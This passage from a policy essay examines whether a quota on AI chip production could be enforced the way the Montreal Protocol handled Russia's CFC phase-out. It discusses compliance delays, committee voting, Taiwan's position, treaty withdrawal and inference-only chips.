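AI chip production is growing. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter continued to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would be more than 160 times as large after a delay as long as Russia's. Nvidia took less time than that to go from the H100, launched in 2022, through the B300 to the Vera Rubin systems it is now shipping. A country that took as long as Russia did would comply only after the period when the limit mattered most.

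Some of the Russian delay was avoidable, since more than three years passed before donors and companies settled the terms of closure. A chip agreement could set the inspection rules and penalties before anyone breached it, but it would still need more frequent meetings. The Montreal committee usually meets twice a year, while Finke notes that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a country could build one between two meetings. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body tighten some limits immediately for thirty days, but that power covers training runs, clusters of chips and research, not the output of chip factories.

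Fabs take longer to build than data centres. A country that wanted to make chips outside the agreement would first have to develop its own fabs, which Scher and colleagues call "a lengthy and conspicuous process". A slow committee could probably cope with a new fab, but it would have more trouble with an existing fab that switched from making phone chips to making AI accelerators.

### Could other countries overrule a chip producer?

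In December 1995 the parties restricted Russia's exports over Russia's objection, which Werksman called "consensus minus one". This worked because many countries were taking part and no other government objected. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would have a say at first, so consensus minus one would mean one country deciding alone. Either country could also veto the technical body's recommendations.

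A larger council might not solve the problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that heavy reliance on consensus can cause gridlock, as it has in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. It suggests either a bilateral deal between the United States and China or a wider agreement that gives the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra votes. A bilateral deal would leave each side free to refuse, and special voting rights could easily protect the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

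Smaller producers would have less protection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Taiwan would not be a member but would accept inspections through a side agreement, much as it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan would have to follow rules on which it had no vote. Imposing rules this way would be simpler than overruling Russia was, but it would depend on American influence over Taiwan and on China's willingness to accept the side agreement.

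Another reason not to let a chip agreement overrule a great power, such as the United States or China, is that the country might leave. No country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, but Finke's survey of earlier treaties shows that limits on military technology have been less durable. Japan left the 1922 naval treaty that limited the size of warships, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty before it expired. Governments increasingly treat AI chips as a source of military and economic power, so these treaties are probably a better guide to withdrawal than the Montreal Protocol.

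### Arguments for and against the Montreal comparison

Several writers on AI have used the Montreal Protocol as a model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent for such institutions and notes that industry moved to safer chemicals, the HFCs. Scher and colleagues draw a narrower lesson, that a government can restrict its own private companies to meet an international commitment, as the United States did when it amended its Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after ratifying the treaty. Finke notes that the ozone treaties began with a convention that mainly promoted research and left the binding limits to a later protocol, and recommends something similar for AI, in which a new organisation would work out during a fixed initial period when to relax the limits.

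Others doubt that the conditions were similar enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the Protocol worked because the science was clear, alternatives existed, and money and technology made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It argues that AI moves faster, involves a wider range of actors and affects competition more immediately. The difference in evidence may matter even more. Scientists had measured ozone loss over Antarctica before the treaty, whereas the danger from superintelligent AI is still a forecast.

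*Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* argues that ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to control than greenhouse gases because few companies used them and safer replacements were available. Many companies and universities develop AI, but very few firms can make the most advanced chips. A fab quota is therefore closer to the CFC limits than to a climate treaty in the number of actors it would have to control.

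Finding a replacement is a bigger problem. HFC-134a could replace CFC-12 in car air conditioners without harming the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a chip that could run existing models but not train new ones, and Scher and Thiergart list such "inference-only chips" among the technologies that need early work. These chips would satisfy customers who only want to use AI, but not the companies a quota is meant to slow down, which are trying to build better models.

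Russia resented the treaty's terms, missed its targets and enforced its own quotas badly, but its plants closed and stayed closed. There were only seven producers, most of the money depended on all of them closing, and a standing committee had been following Russia's case for years. This is the best argument for the Russian precedent, and it does not depend on replacements or settled science. AI chip production is at least as concentrated as Russian CFC production was, which *The Closing Window* calls "a governance asset". Governments could also set up the committee early, as Victor recommended for other treaties, so that a small standing committee could gain experience and legitimacy from routine questions before a serious case arose.

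However, the Russian plants closed when closure cost their owners very little. Nobody has tried the method on a profitable producer with growing sales and a powerful government behind it. Even in Russia, quotas did not stop production from doubling just before the plants closed, and demand for AI chips is far stronger than demand for CFCs was.

A quota that only froze chip production would restrict producers much less than closure and might even raise their profits. The chip industry could therefore be easier to win over than the CFC makers were. But a freeze would also make cheating more profitable, so inspectors would need to measure the output of running factories accurately, which nobody managed to do in Russia.

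The full Russian package would fit a weaker producer better. A country with a small, unprofitable AI fab might agree to dismantle it in return for money and a guaranteed supply of foreign chips, particularly if the country could not buy new equipment. That would keep production concentrated in a few places and make a quota easier to police. The package would do little against TSMC, or against a Chinese industry that Beijing considered essential to its security.
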